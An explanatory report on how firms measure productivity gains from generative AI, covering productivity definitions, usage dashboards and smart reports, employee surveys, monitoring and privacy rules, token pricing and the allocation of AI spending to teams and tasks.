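# Measuring AI productivity gains in firms: usage tracking, spending and model selection

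## What counts as a productivity gain in a firm

Productivity is the ratio of what a firm produces to what it uses to produce it. Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, has given managers a new reason to care about that ratio, because it costs money every month and its benefits are hard to see. Many companies now log which employees use AI, what each team spends on it, and which AI model (the trained system that produces the answers) handles each task. Some let software choose the model to limit spending. To tell from these logs whether the firm gets more work done for its money, a manager also needs a definition of output, a count of everything used to produce it, and an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

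### Output, inputs and quality

Statisticians use two main measures. Labour productivity is output per hour:

labour productivity = output ÷ hours worked

Total factor productivity divides the same output by all the inputs that a statistician can count:

total factor productivity = output ÷ combined inputs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* combines labour, capital (such as machines and software), energy, materials and bought-in services into one measure of inputs, weighting each by its share of cost.

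The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* uses an example about digging trenches to show how far the two measures can diverge. Alice's firm digs a mile of trench a day with ten people. Bob's firm digs the same mile with two people and an excavator, so its labour productivity is five times Alice's. But the excavator costs as much as eight employees, and once Bob counts it, the two firms are equally efficient. Carlos also has two people and an excavator, but his firm digs a mile and a half a day, so only his firm gets more out of the same resources.

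A support team that answers 10% more queries per hour after buying AI has raised its labour productivity by 10%, but the firm is no better off if the AI cost as much as the extra answers were worth. The OECD gives the general reason for preferring a broader measure that counts other inputs as well as labour: output per hour changes whenever the firm changes the amount of another input.

In this report, a productivity gain means more output of the same quality from the same inputs, or the same output from fewer inputs. The definition includes quality because lowering the standard is the easiest way to raise almost any count of output. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two analysts who use the same model to draft a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. The first checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in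 thirty-four minutes. The second likes the draft and sends it without checking, finishing in six minutes. The second analyst looks far more productive if only time is measured, but someone else will have to deal with the two wrong figures later.

Lijo proposes reporting errors alongside the minutes saved, together with the correction time per error at which the two cancel out. This break-even time is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks breaks even at 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes per error, so it saves the firm time overall if correcting an error takes less than ten hours.

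Quality is hardest to measure in the kind of work where office AI is most common. The Australian Bureau of Statistics, in *Experimental Estimates of Industry Multifactor Productivity, 2007* (2007), warned that the usual statistical adjustments may fail for services, because changes in service quality are hard to measure objectively. The resulting error can overstate or understate productivity. For example, a consultancy that writes better reports, but the same number of them, will see no gain if it counts reports.

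### What a company buys

AI models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, each roughly four characters of English, and providers measure usage in tokens. A company may pay a fixed fee per employee regardless of use (a seat licence) or pay for the tokens its staff and systems use (usage-based billing). An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by calling a model repeatedly. For example, it might read a code base, edit a file, run the tests and try again. Each call uses tokens, so one instruction to an agent can cost far more than one question to a chatbot.

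Tokens are a good unit for measuring intensity of use. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a national index that would convert AI providers' usage figures into a standard token unit to show how heavily each industry uses AI. The index would count a thousand tokens the same whether they were used on a discarded draft or a signed contract.

### From spending to profit

AI spending can raise a firm's profit only if each of several steps succeeds. The firm buys access, employees use it, their use saves time on a task, the saved time turns into finished output, and the output brings in revenue or lowers costs.

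A firm that measures AI use by counting licences will overstate it in some teams and miss it in others. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in eleven occupations well suited to chatbots. Where the employer supplied a chatbot but neither encouraged its use nor offered training, about 57% of workers had ever used one at work. The figure was 41% where the employer had done none of these things and 93% where it had done all three, though only 28% of that last group used a chatbot daily.

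Using AI does not reliably save time. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a Bank of Korea survey of 5,512 workers in mid-2025, Suh and Oh (2026) found that working time fell by an average of 3.8% among people who had used AI in the previous week. For about half of them it barely changed, and a few needed longer than before. Some of the time saved is spent checking the output. Axios' *Sure, AI is speeding up work — it's also creating more* (2026) reports a survey by Workday, which makes personnel software, in which 85% of respondents said AI saved them one to seven hours a week, but about 37% of that time went on correcting, rewriting and verifying. Estimates also depend on which occupations are studied. Humlum told Fortune (2025) that most earlier research had looked at the occupations where savings are largest, and that a broader survey finds much smaller savings.

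Some of the extra work falls on people who do not use AI, so a log of AI users would not include it. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 10% of Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of AI, mostly watching for and responding to their students' use of it.

How workers use the time they save is the least settled part of the chain. In the Korean survey, the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, effectively zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job. But they estimate that such leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points of time at work, well short of the 3.8% saving, so some of the time probably went elsewhere. The near-zero correlation also calls for some caution, because workers had to estimate their current output relative to a pre-AI level of 100, and noise in such estimates pulls the correlation towards zero.

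In Denmark, by contrast, 85% of chatbot users said they moved saved time to other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks (they could give more than one answer). The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, and neither observed what people did. The difference matters less for a firm's measurements than it might seem. Official statistics count coffee breaks as hours worked, so when saved time goes to a longer break, hours, output and labour productivity all stay the same. When it goes to another task, measured productivity rises only if somebody counts that task's output.

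Finished output can still be worthless. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp call AI-generated material that looks polished but has little substance "workslop". It increases the sender's output but wastes the recipient's time. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* cites the researchers' estimate that 40% of US workers received workslop in a recent month.

A firm that can write twice as many reports earns more only if clients want more reports. If they don't, the gain has to come from lower costs. The firm still pays a salaried employee for an hour saved, so it gains only if it hires fewer people or gives that employee other useful work. Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in employment or wage bills by December 2024 between Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not, so the time savings that workers reported had not yet lowered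 labour costs. The savings may have led to more or better output, but the study could not test this because its data on firms' finances ended in 2022. Gains can also take years after the spending to appear in company accounts.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose a whole job takes one unit of time, and AI speeds up a share s of it by a factor of k. The untouched part still takes 1 − s. The accelerated part now takes s/k. The job as a whole becomes faster by

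1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

If the part of the work that takes 30% of the original time (s = 0.3) is done twice as fast (k = 2), the total time falls to 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 of the original. Output per hour is then 1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18 times the original, a gain of about 18%. If that part took no time, output per hour would be 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 times the original, a gain of about 43%.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
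| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| 30% | 18% | 37% | 43% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 426% | 900% |

The formula is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors speeds up a program only so far. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) applies it to chip design: making a fifth of the work 20 times faster makes the whole only 1.235 times faster. In software, the consultancy Bain put writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of development work, according to the blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. Doubling the speed of that part would make development 14–21% faster overall.

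The ceiling depends on s, which can change. An assistant that completes lines of code covers a small share of a programmer's job, while an agent that also reads the bug report, runs the tests and drafts the documentation covers a larger one. The table shows how much more a firm gains from increasing the share than from extra speed on the same share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which treats the part of a task needing fresh human thought as the slow part, adds that a firm can also get around the limit by using its agents to take on more routine work in the same time.

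The formula also assumes that the rest of the job takes as long as before, but with AI it often takes longer. If AI makes 30% of a job twice as fast but adds checking equal to 15% of the original time, the gain is zero. Wang describes a worse case, in which an agent produces more candidate designs than engineers and testing tools can examine, so the number of drafts rises while fewer changes are accepted.

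Most of a model's speed advantage can disappear once the time spent checking and redoing its work is counted. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested models on work tasks from 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average, while GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, needed about 4.5 minutes, making it 90 times faster. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review a draft, and graders preferred the model's version only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, and the speedup falls to 1.12 times. If the expert instead asks the model again after each failure, the speedup is 1.39 times.

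Models have improved a great deal since, and better drafts mean less redoing, but they do not shorten the review. Lijo calculates that even if every draft were usable, this way of working could be no more than about 3.6 times faster than the unaided expert, or 3.7 times if the model produced drafts instantly. Patwardhan and colleagues counted no time for reviewing the human expert's work, which many firms would also check, so the comparison is biased against AI in this respect.

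### The counterfactual

Every figure for time saved compares work done with AI to a counterfactual, which is how the same work would have gone without it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual for a single task, because the employee either used AI on that task or did not. A dashboard that credits one email with twelve saved minutes is therefore showing an estimate. A company can estimate the average time saved across many tasks or people, provided it has a fair comparison group.

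Last year's figures are a poor guide to what a firm would have produced this year without AI, because other things change too. Suppose a support team resolved 1,000 queries a week before it got AI and 1,150 afterwards. Over the same months, new recruits learned the job and the company fixed a fault that had confused customers. If a similar team without AI went from 1,000 to 1,100, then 100 of the extra 150 queries would probably have come anyway, and AI accounts for about 50. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two teams would have changed by the same amount without AI, and it misses any effect of AI that reaches both teams.

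Employment of early-career workers had been falling in occupations exposed to AI, and a before-and-after comparison would have suggested that chatbots were the cause. In their Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard split the trend by whether the employer had adopted chatbots and found that the adopters were not driving the decline.

Comparing users with non-users at one point in time can mislead, because the people who take up a new tool first may already have been quicker. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning access to AI.

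### Use, benefit and price

When managers ask whether AI is "working", they often mean one of three things: whether people use it, whether it helps them, or whether it is worth its price. Usage logs can show whether people use it. Whether it helps depends on the quality of the work and on what would have happened without AI, and logs record neither. Whether it is worth its price also depends on all the costs, of which the AI bill may be the smallest. In the GDPval calculation, an expert's work on a task cost $361 and a review cost $86, while the model's draft cost less than a dollar.

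Measuring time saved and measuring money saved can lead to different conclusions. A $30 monthly seat licence for an employee who costs the firm $60 an hour covers its cost if it saves half an hour of useful time a month, which is too little for most measurements to detect. An agent may finish a repair in one hour that would take an engineer four, but the firm still loses money if the agent's tokens cost more than the engineer's pay for those four hours.

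## How companies record who uses AI and for what

A company can get records of AI use from its list of licences, the AI vendor's servers, its own gateway, programming tools or employees' computers. A licence list shows who has access but not what work they do with it. The vendor's transcripts contain whole conversations, but only from that vendor's products.

### Licences and logins

The simplest way to record AI use is to count seats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise workspace analytics guide* (2026) treats adoption as a funnel with four stages: seats bought, seats assigned to employees, employees who have started using ChatGPT, and employees who use it every week. OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* defines an activated seat as one whose user has sent at least one message, and a weekly active user as someone who sent at least one message in the last full week.

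Suppose a company buys 1,000 seats and assigns 900 of them. Of those employees, 700 have sent a message at some point and 450 did so last week. The company could truthfully report adoption as 90%, 70% or 45%. None of these figures distinguishes an employee who asked for a synonym from one who ran an agent all week. OpenAI also counts "power users", meaning people in the top fifth by number of messages who used at least three tools. Because every group of users has a top fifth, this count is a poor measure of how heavily the company uses AI overall.

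The funnel is useful for showing where a rollout has stalled. If most employees have a seat but few have sent a message, the company probably has a training problem. The guide suggests running a training session for one lagging team and comparing its activity in the two to four weeks before and after. That comparison may show that the team now uses ChatGPT more, but it doesn't measure the team's work.

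### Dashboards, gateways and coding tools

A vendor's dashboard for administrators adds detail about how much each person uses the product. OpenAI's export has a row for each user, with the number of messages they sent, the models and tools they used, and their rank within the company by number of messages. A similar dashboard from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows active members, conversations, file operations, spending by model and estimated time saved, according to *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans*.

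These records need no effort from employees, but the units are hard to interpret. A message may be a question to a chatbot or an instruction that starts an hour of work by an agent. OpenAI warns that its count of tool messages may not match the number of actions a user sees, and that its raw system records give different totals from its dashboard.

A company can keep its own record of AI use with a gateway, which is software that forwards requests from the company's applications to model providers. Each request includes a key that identifies the application or team. The gateway logs the time, the key, the model, the number of input and output tokens, and any error. The company can also store the text. Because requests to every provider pass through the gateway, it logs them all using the same definitions.

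Gateway logs work best for software that the company runs itself, such as a support chatbot. When an employee opens a commercial chatbot in a browser, the gateway usually doesn't record it because the browser connects straight to the vendor. The log may also fail to identify people. If forty employees use an internal assistant that runs on one key, the gateway records one user unless the assistant attaches an employee's identifier to each request. A single task can also produce many requests. An agent that calls a model sixty times to repair one fault creates sixty log entries, and the company can group them only if the agent labels them as one job.

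Programming tools produce the most detailed usage data, because code passes through systems that already record every change. OpenAI's daily figures for Codex, its agent for coding and other computer work, cover conversations, credits used (OpenAI's unit of usage), completed code reviews and the severity of review comments. The dashboard for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows accepted lines of code, pull requests and a leaderboard of users. An accepted line is one the programmer initially kept, but it may be deleted later.

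Some products connect this telemetry to later stages of the work. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, lets a company compare teams that use Codex more or less by how often they release code, how long their changes take and how often those changes fail. These measures are closer to output, but teams that use Codex heavily may differ from the others in many ways.

The Claude Code dashboard also calculates an "estimated productivity lift" and the time recovered per year. Anthropic shows every formula on the page and lets the company change the inputs, which helps users see how much the results depend on assumptions. For example, if a formula counts one hour saved for each of 2,000 pull requests, the total is 2,000 hours. If a manager changes the assumption to two hours, the total doubles without any change in how people work.

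### Monitoring software on employees' computers

Some employers install software that records which application or website an employee has open and for how long. It can cover AI tools from every vendor, including tools the employer has not approved. *Measuring AI Impact on Business Productivity*, a report by ActivTrak, covers 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations that use ActivTrak's monitoring software. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of employees using AI rose from 53% to 80%, and the average number of AI tools per organisation rose from two to seven.

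Time spent in an AI tool is a poor measure of what the tool did. An agent can work for an hour in the background while the employee reads email, and an AI feature inside a word processor may look like ordinary word processing. ActivTrak found the highest "productivity", 95%, among employees who spent 7–10% of their working hours in AI tools. Its guide does not define the productivity figure, and only 3% of users fell in that range, so they may have had unusual jobs. ActivTrak says the relationship appeared in its own data and is not guaranteed to hold in other organisations.

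ActivTrak also reports that "productive hours" rose by 5%, to 6 hours 36 minutes a day. But hours are an input, so this rise does not show a productivity gain.

### Anthropic's smart reports

All these records count events. Anthropic's smart reports instead use Claude to read employees' conversations with the model. The reports entered beta testing in September 2026, and *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (Anthropic, 2026) announced their general release on 28 October.

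To create a smart report, an administrator chooses a team, a period and the products to include (chat, Claude Code or Cowork, which is Anthropic's agent for office work), and can add questions for Claude to answer. Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, written during the beta, gives a maximum period of 28 days. Claude then reads a sample of the team's transcripts, groups them into "workstreams" (kinds of work), assigns spending to each group and writes up the findings, usually within a few hours.

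The report shows each workstream's share of sessions beside its share of spending. For a sales team, it might show that summaries of client calls make up half the sessions but cost little, while a few long research jobs account for most of the spending. It gives the average cost of a session for each type of deliverable, such as analysis, documentation, drafts and code. It also gives the number and cost of personal sessions and of sessions that produced nothing usable. A manager can click on a workstream to see its sessions ranked by cost, each with a one-paragraph summary.

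Another part of the report lists points of friction, such as a missing connection to another system, a failed tool, an answer that did not match the request, or repeated rework. Finding these problems is probably the most dependable use of the reports, because administrators can test a fix without estimating how productive the team would have been without AI. If thirty sessions failed because Claude could not open the customer database, an administrator can fix the connection and see whether the failures stop. The report also suggests repeated tasks that the team could turn into "skills", which are saved instructions for Claude that colleagues can share.

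### OpenAI's admin analytics

OpenAI's *How to connect AI usage to business value* (16 September 2026) describes the company's own version, the ChatGPT Admin Console, which combines data on usage, cost, types of task and some measures of outcome. It covers Codex and ChatGPT Work, a product for longer, multi-step tasks.

The Task insights feature sorts conversations into broad categories and shows how they vary by topic or department. It doesn't summarize individual conversations, so a manager learns less from it than from a smart report. For example, a chart might show that the finance department mostly uses ChatGPT for writing, but not whether employees are writing budgets or personal messages. The chart also has no rows for departments with fewer than ten members.

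For outcomes, the console offers employee survey results and figures on Codex's contributions to software work. OpenAI says the survey results "do not represent a causal ROI [return on investment] measurement".

The Admin plugin, which OpenAI released in August 2026, lets an administrator ask about the same system in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026) describes questions about activity, credits and permissions, and actions such as raising a team's spending limit. It lists no function for measuring outcomes, but it reports that automated workflows in OpenAI's own IT department resolved about 45% of support tickets. This figure is more informative than a count of messages because a resolved ticket is a unit of finished work. To judge the gain, a manager would also want to know how many employees had to reopen their tickets and how many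 tickets simpler automation could have handled.

### Surveys inside the product

Both vendors also ask employees directly. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes a small card that appears at a natural break in the work and takes about 90 seconds to complete. Employers can change the questions. One default question is about the most valuable thing the employee has done with Claude recently, and how they could tell that the outcome was better than it would have been without Claude. This prompts employees to make a comparison that no log contains, but the question covers only successes and assumes that there was an improvement.

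OpenAI's *Managing impact surveys in Admin Console* sets out a fixed list of questions. Employees estimate how many hours a week ChatGPT saves them and say whether they agree with statements such as "ChatGPT has improved the quality of my work." The statements are all favourable to ChatGPT, and people tend to agree with survey statements. OpenAI schedules its own surveys 120 and 240 days after a company's workspace opens, when employees have had time to form habits.

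Because both surveys appear inside the product, people who have stopped using it are unlikely to answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 employees respond and report saving three hours a week on average. The total saving could be anywhere from 300 hours a week, if nobody else saves any time, to 3,000, if everyone else saves as much. More responses would narrow this range, as would a separate email survey that also reached people who do not use AI.

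### What these reports can establish

The figures that vendors present as results rest on different kinds of evidence, and each leaves something for the company to find out.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What the company still has to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliverables by type (smart reports) | Claude's reading of sampled transcripts | Whether they were correct and anyone used them |
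| Estimated productivity lift (Claude Code) | A formula with adjustable assumptions | How long the work would have taken otherwise |
| Hours saved per week (ChatGPT surveys) | Employees' own estimates | What other employees saved, and what they did with the time |
| Code reviews completed (Codex) | An automatic log | Whether the reviews caught real faults |

Sampling adds some error to a smart report, though often not much. If Claude reads n randomly chosen sessions and a share p of them belong to one workstream, the 95% margin of error is about

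1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a workstream that makes up 10% of sessions, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 400 sessions and about 0.4 points with 20,000. In Anthropic's announcement, an engineer at the website company Wix says each of its reports draws on tens of thousands of sessions. A report on a small team would draw on far fewer.

Spending is harder to sample than sessions, because a few long jobs can account for most of it. If 990 sessions cost $1 each and another ten cost $200 each, those ten make up two-thirds of the spending. A random sample of 100 of these sessions would miss all ten about a third of the time, and the report would then be very misleading about where the money went. Anthropic does not explain in its guide how Claude chooses the sample, so a company should check any surprising figure against its full spending records.

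A larger sample does not correct classification errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions produced nothing usable. If Claude correctly identifies 45 of them but mislabels 5% of the other 950, the report will show about 93 failures, nearly twice the true number, and more than half of those sessions will have produced something usable. A company can check Claude's labels by asking people who know the work to label a random set of sessions themselves. It should repeat the check when the vendor changes the model, since a new model may classify the same work differently and create an apparent trend.

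Even a perfect reading of the transcripts would leave some errors, because a transcript usually ends when the employee has a draft. It does not show whether a client accepted the draft or a colleague spent an hour correcting it. A smart report that lists forty market analyses therefore gives only a count of documents, some of which may be workslop.

OpenAI's own research has the same limitation. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. These figures show a very large change in how people work, but they do not measure how much more legal work or research the company completed. The Next Web points out that the study has no data on whether agents improved the quality of the work or reduced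 the total time needed to finish it.

Above all, the reports lack a comparison group. Transcripts cover only work done with AI, so they don't show how similar work went without it. A model can guess how long a task would have taken by hand, but even an accurate guess may overstate the time saved. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task estimated to need more than eight hours of expert work rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. Some of those users might otherwise have spent that time on the task, but others would never have attempted it, and their gain is the value of the extra result.

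### The vendors' case, and their interest

Vendors have a good argument that examining the work done with AI is better than counting logins. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said on LinkedIn that AI "needs to be measured by work accomplished", CFO Dive reported. Her framework counts the tasks that AI performs successfully and the full cost of completing them. OpenAI adds that a growing bill could reflect waste, useful experiments or a process the business is coming to depend on. A manager cannot tell which from the bill alone, but can start to by looking at the kinds of task behind it.

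But a record of the task does not show its value. Analysts cautioned that the spending controls and usage analytics OpenAI added to ChatGPT Enterprise could not show how costs lead to business benefits, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI adds spend controls and usage analytics to ChatGPT Enterprise*.

The vendors also gain when customers conclude that AI is worth paying for. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, notes that corporate customers account for a reported 80% of Anthropic's business. Anthropic's guide suggests using smart reports to "bring evidence to renewals", meaning discussions about whether to keep paying for Claude. That evidence comes from the seller's own model, which classified the work and judged which sessions were useful. The reports may still be accurate, and they do include wasted sessions and their cost, but a company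 has good reason to choose its own measure of success before opening them.

### Use that leaves no record

If an employee pastes a document into a personal chatbot account on their phone, the company has no record of it. Such use may be common. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey found many chatbot users even at workplaces that had neither supplied nor promoted chatbots, where a count of company licences would have shown no use.

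Such hidden use can distort comparisons between teams. Suppose AI raises the output of anyone who uses it by 10%. In a team with licences, 90% of people use it, while 40% of a team without licences use it through personal accounts. The first team's output rises by 9% and the second's by 4%, so a manager who assumes the second team works without AI would find a gain of only about 5%. ActivTrak calls unapproved use a source of measurement error as well as a risk. Its software can detect some of that use on company computers, but not on an employee's own phone. An anonymous survey may find more, provided employees believe they won't be punished for answering honestly.

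Approved tools cause a similar problem when a company buys several. Worklytics, which has a commercial interest because it sells a product that combines usage records from different vendors, says each vendor's dashboard uses its own definitions and leaves out other vendors' tools. An employee who researches a proposal in ChatGPT and writes it in Claude counts as an active user in both systems, and the proposal may appear as two pieces of work. To count people correctly, the company has to match accounts across vendors, usually by email address.

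### Privacy and the limits on monitoring

Records that show more detail about the work also reveal more about the employee doing it. Wilkins describes smart reports as a tool for spying on employees and doubts whether Anthropic can keep sessions anonymous, because people had identified participants in an earlier "anonymized" dataset it released.

Anthropic says companies should not use smart reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions. The reports are off by default, and they replace each name with "User". An owner of the company's account can allow viewers to reveal names, and the system logs each time someone does. Even when names are hidden, a manager of a team of three may be able to guess who "User" is from the summary. Claude does not summarise sessions about restricted topics, such as health, religion, union activity or complaints about harassment, and managers cannot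 ask questions about these topics. This protection depends on Claude recognising the topic.

The rule against judging individuals covers smart reports, but other records in the same systems contain names. Anthropic's spending export lists each user's email address with their token use and spending, and its survey export links written answers to email addresses. OpenAI includes names in survey exports only if the company turns that setting on, but its usage export ranks named employees by number of messages. A company that wants to prevent managers from judging people by their AI use needs to restrict these files too. Employees may also answer surveys less honestly if they know their names are attached.

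OpenAI leaves Task insights off by default for companies that store their data in the European Union. For other companies, it is on unless an administrator turns it off.

The law may require a company to tell its staff about monitoring. In New York State, section 52-c of the Civil Rights Law, in force since May 2022, applies to private employers that monitor employees' email, phone calls or internet use. They must give new employees written notice, obtain their acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. The rule plainly covers software that records visits to AI websites, and it probably covers reading chatbot transcripts too. It does not limit what an employer may do with the records.

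## How AI spending is counted and assigned to work

A company that pays for AI by the token can trace most of its bill to individual model calls. Matching each call to a piece of work is harder. The bill also excludes some of the cost of using AI, especially the time people spend checking its output.

### The token bill

Each time an application or an agent calls a model, the provider charges for up to four kinds of token:

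cost of a call = (new input × input price) + (cache writes × write price) + (cache reads × read price) + (output × output price)

Input is everything the model reads, including the instruction, any documents and the conversation so far. The cache temporarily stores input the model has already processed. Putting text into it usually costs a little more than ordinary input, but rereading that text costs far less. Output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning before it answers, which users often don't see. OpenAI explains in its price list for ChatGPT Enterprise that a higher reasoning setting doesn't change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens. On GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's flagship models, a 500-token answer costs 2 cents, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it would add 80 cents.

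The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing* in autumn 2026. The write prices are for the shortest storage period, 30 minutes at OpenAI and five minutes at Anthropic.

| Model | New input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
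| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 10.00 |

These are standard rates. OpenAI charges half as much for Astra jobs that can wait and three times as much for its fastest service, so the price of the same tokens on the same model can vary sixfold.

To see what real work costs at these prices, take the usage data in Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), *Re-Reading Is Not Free*. They recorded ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, which came to 42 sessions and almost a billion tokens. This is the average session at Opus 5.5 prices:

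| Type of token | Tokens | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cache reads | 22,392,000 | $4.48 |
| Cache writes | 1,150,000 | $5.75 |
| Output | 86,000 | $1.72 |
| New input | 4,000 | $0.02 |
| Total | 23,632,000 | $11.97 |

The engineer made about 18 requests per session, so each request cost about 67 cents. Without the cache, the session would have cost about $96. The engineer actually used several models, most of them older, and Opus 5.5 might need more or fewer tokens for the same work.

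Output accounted for only 14% of the spending. An agent sends the model the whole conversation again at every step, including each file it has opened and each test result, so it reads far more than it writes. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports the same pattern in another eight days of agent work, with 437 input tokens for every output token and 97.1% of the input coming from the cache. By contrast, Anthropic's worked example is a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. It costs 52.5 cents with caching, and output makes up 71% of that. A manager who planned from that example would try to shorten the answers, although most of the cost of a real session probably comes from what the agent rereads.

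Headline prices can mislead for the same reason. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same input and output prices as Astra, $8 and $40, but half the price for cache reads. That difference makes the session above $4.48 cheaper.

### Why the cost of one task varies

The same request costs more late in a session than early on. In the longer sessions that Vartziotis and colleagues recorded, the average step read about 70,000 tokens from the cache at the start and 372,000 by the end. At Opus 5.5 prices, those reads cost 1.4 cents a step at the start and 7.4 cents by the end. If the cache then expires while the engineer is at lunch, the next step has to store all 372,000 tokens again, which costs $1.86.

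An agent also chooses its own steps and may choose differently each time, so the cost of the same task can vary. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 real issues from open-source software, with each model attempting each issue four times. For the same model and issue, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents often reopened and re-edited the same files.

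The cost was also hard to predict. Experts' estimates of how long an issue would take a person to fix were only weakly related to the tokens the models used on it, and the models consistently underestimated their own use. They also tended to use more tokens on issues that none of them could fix than on issues that all of them could. These models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old or more, so the exact ratios may have changed. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that specifying some tasks carefully can substantially reduce token use, and that a cheap trial run can help predict the cost of a new task.

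Because a few tasks cost far more than the rest, a company should budget with the average cost per task, which can be well above the typical cost. If nine tasks cost $1 each and the tenth costs $31, the average is $4.

### Seat licences

Seat licences add a fixed cost, and the amount of usage they include varies. Anthropic's Team plan costs $20–25 a month for a standard seat and $100–125 for a premium one, with some usage included. Seats on its usage-based Enterprise plans include no usage, and Anthropic bills every token separately at standard rates. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, reports that an Enterprise seat costs $20 a month, so 500 seats would cost a firm $10,000 a month before usage charges.

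Dividing a fixed fee by the number of tasks can give a misleading cost per task. For the same $25 monthly seat, the cost appears to be 50 cents a task if an employee completes 50 tasks in a month, and 5 cents if the employee sends 500 trivial requests.

### Assigning the bill to teams and projects

The most reliable way to assign spending is to label each call when it happens. On Anthropic's developer platform, a company can create a separate workspace for each product or team, each with its own line in the cost report, according to Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude*. A gateway's keys can separate spending in the same way across several providers, and an application can tag each request with details such as a project name or client number. Spending from untagged requests goes into an unallocated total, and token counts alone won't show where it belongs.

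Employees using a chat product don't attach keys or tags. Claude Enterprise instead breaks down their spending by person, team and model, and its exports closely match the invoice. According to Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend*, companies can also send these figures to outside cost-management tools, such as CloudZero, to see them beside their other cloud costs.

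A team is often too large a unit for tracking AI spending. Anthropic advises administrators to start with four to six groups and warns that more than eight to ten become hard to manage. If one engineering group maintains three products, administrators can't tell from its total spending what each product cost. Cost codes, which Anthropic added to Claude Enterprise in beta in November 2026, let a company assign spending to a project, client or department using labels from its own accounts. Law firms and consultancies have long recorded staff hours this way, and they know that if somebody works for two clients under one code, one client's costs are assigned to the other.

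Companies use budgets to divide AI spending in advance. An ordinary group cap in Anthropic's Claude Enterprise gives each member the same limit. A pooled group budget, generally available since 28 October 2026, gives the whole group one shared amount. If ten people have limits of $200 each, someone with a $700 job has to stop at $200 or ask for more, even if the others spend almost nothing. With a pooled budget of $2,000, that person can finish the job but may leave too little for everyone else.

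The finance department can then either show each team its costs ("showback") or deduct them from the team's budget ("chargeback"). When teams share a system, each team's share of the cost depends heavily on how the company splits the bill. Suppose the support and legal departments share an assistant that costs $10,000 a month. Support sends 90% of the requests, but legal's requests contain long contracts and account for 60% of the token cost. Legal would pay $1,000 if the company split the bill by number of requests and $6,000 if it used token cost. Splitting by token cost is fairer here because each department pays for what it used.

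Even a detailed usage log may not show what the work was. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at the software company JetBrains that counted the tokens in every coding-agent call made by 404 engineers. The log did not show what any call was for. The paper recommends recording at the gateway which issue or task each session served. A company that does this can add up the cost of a finished task, including failed attempts.

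### A common format for AI bills

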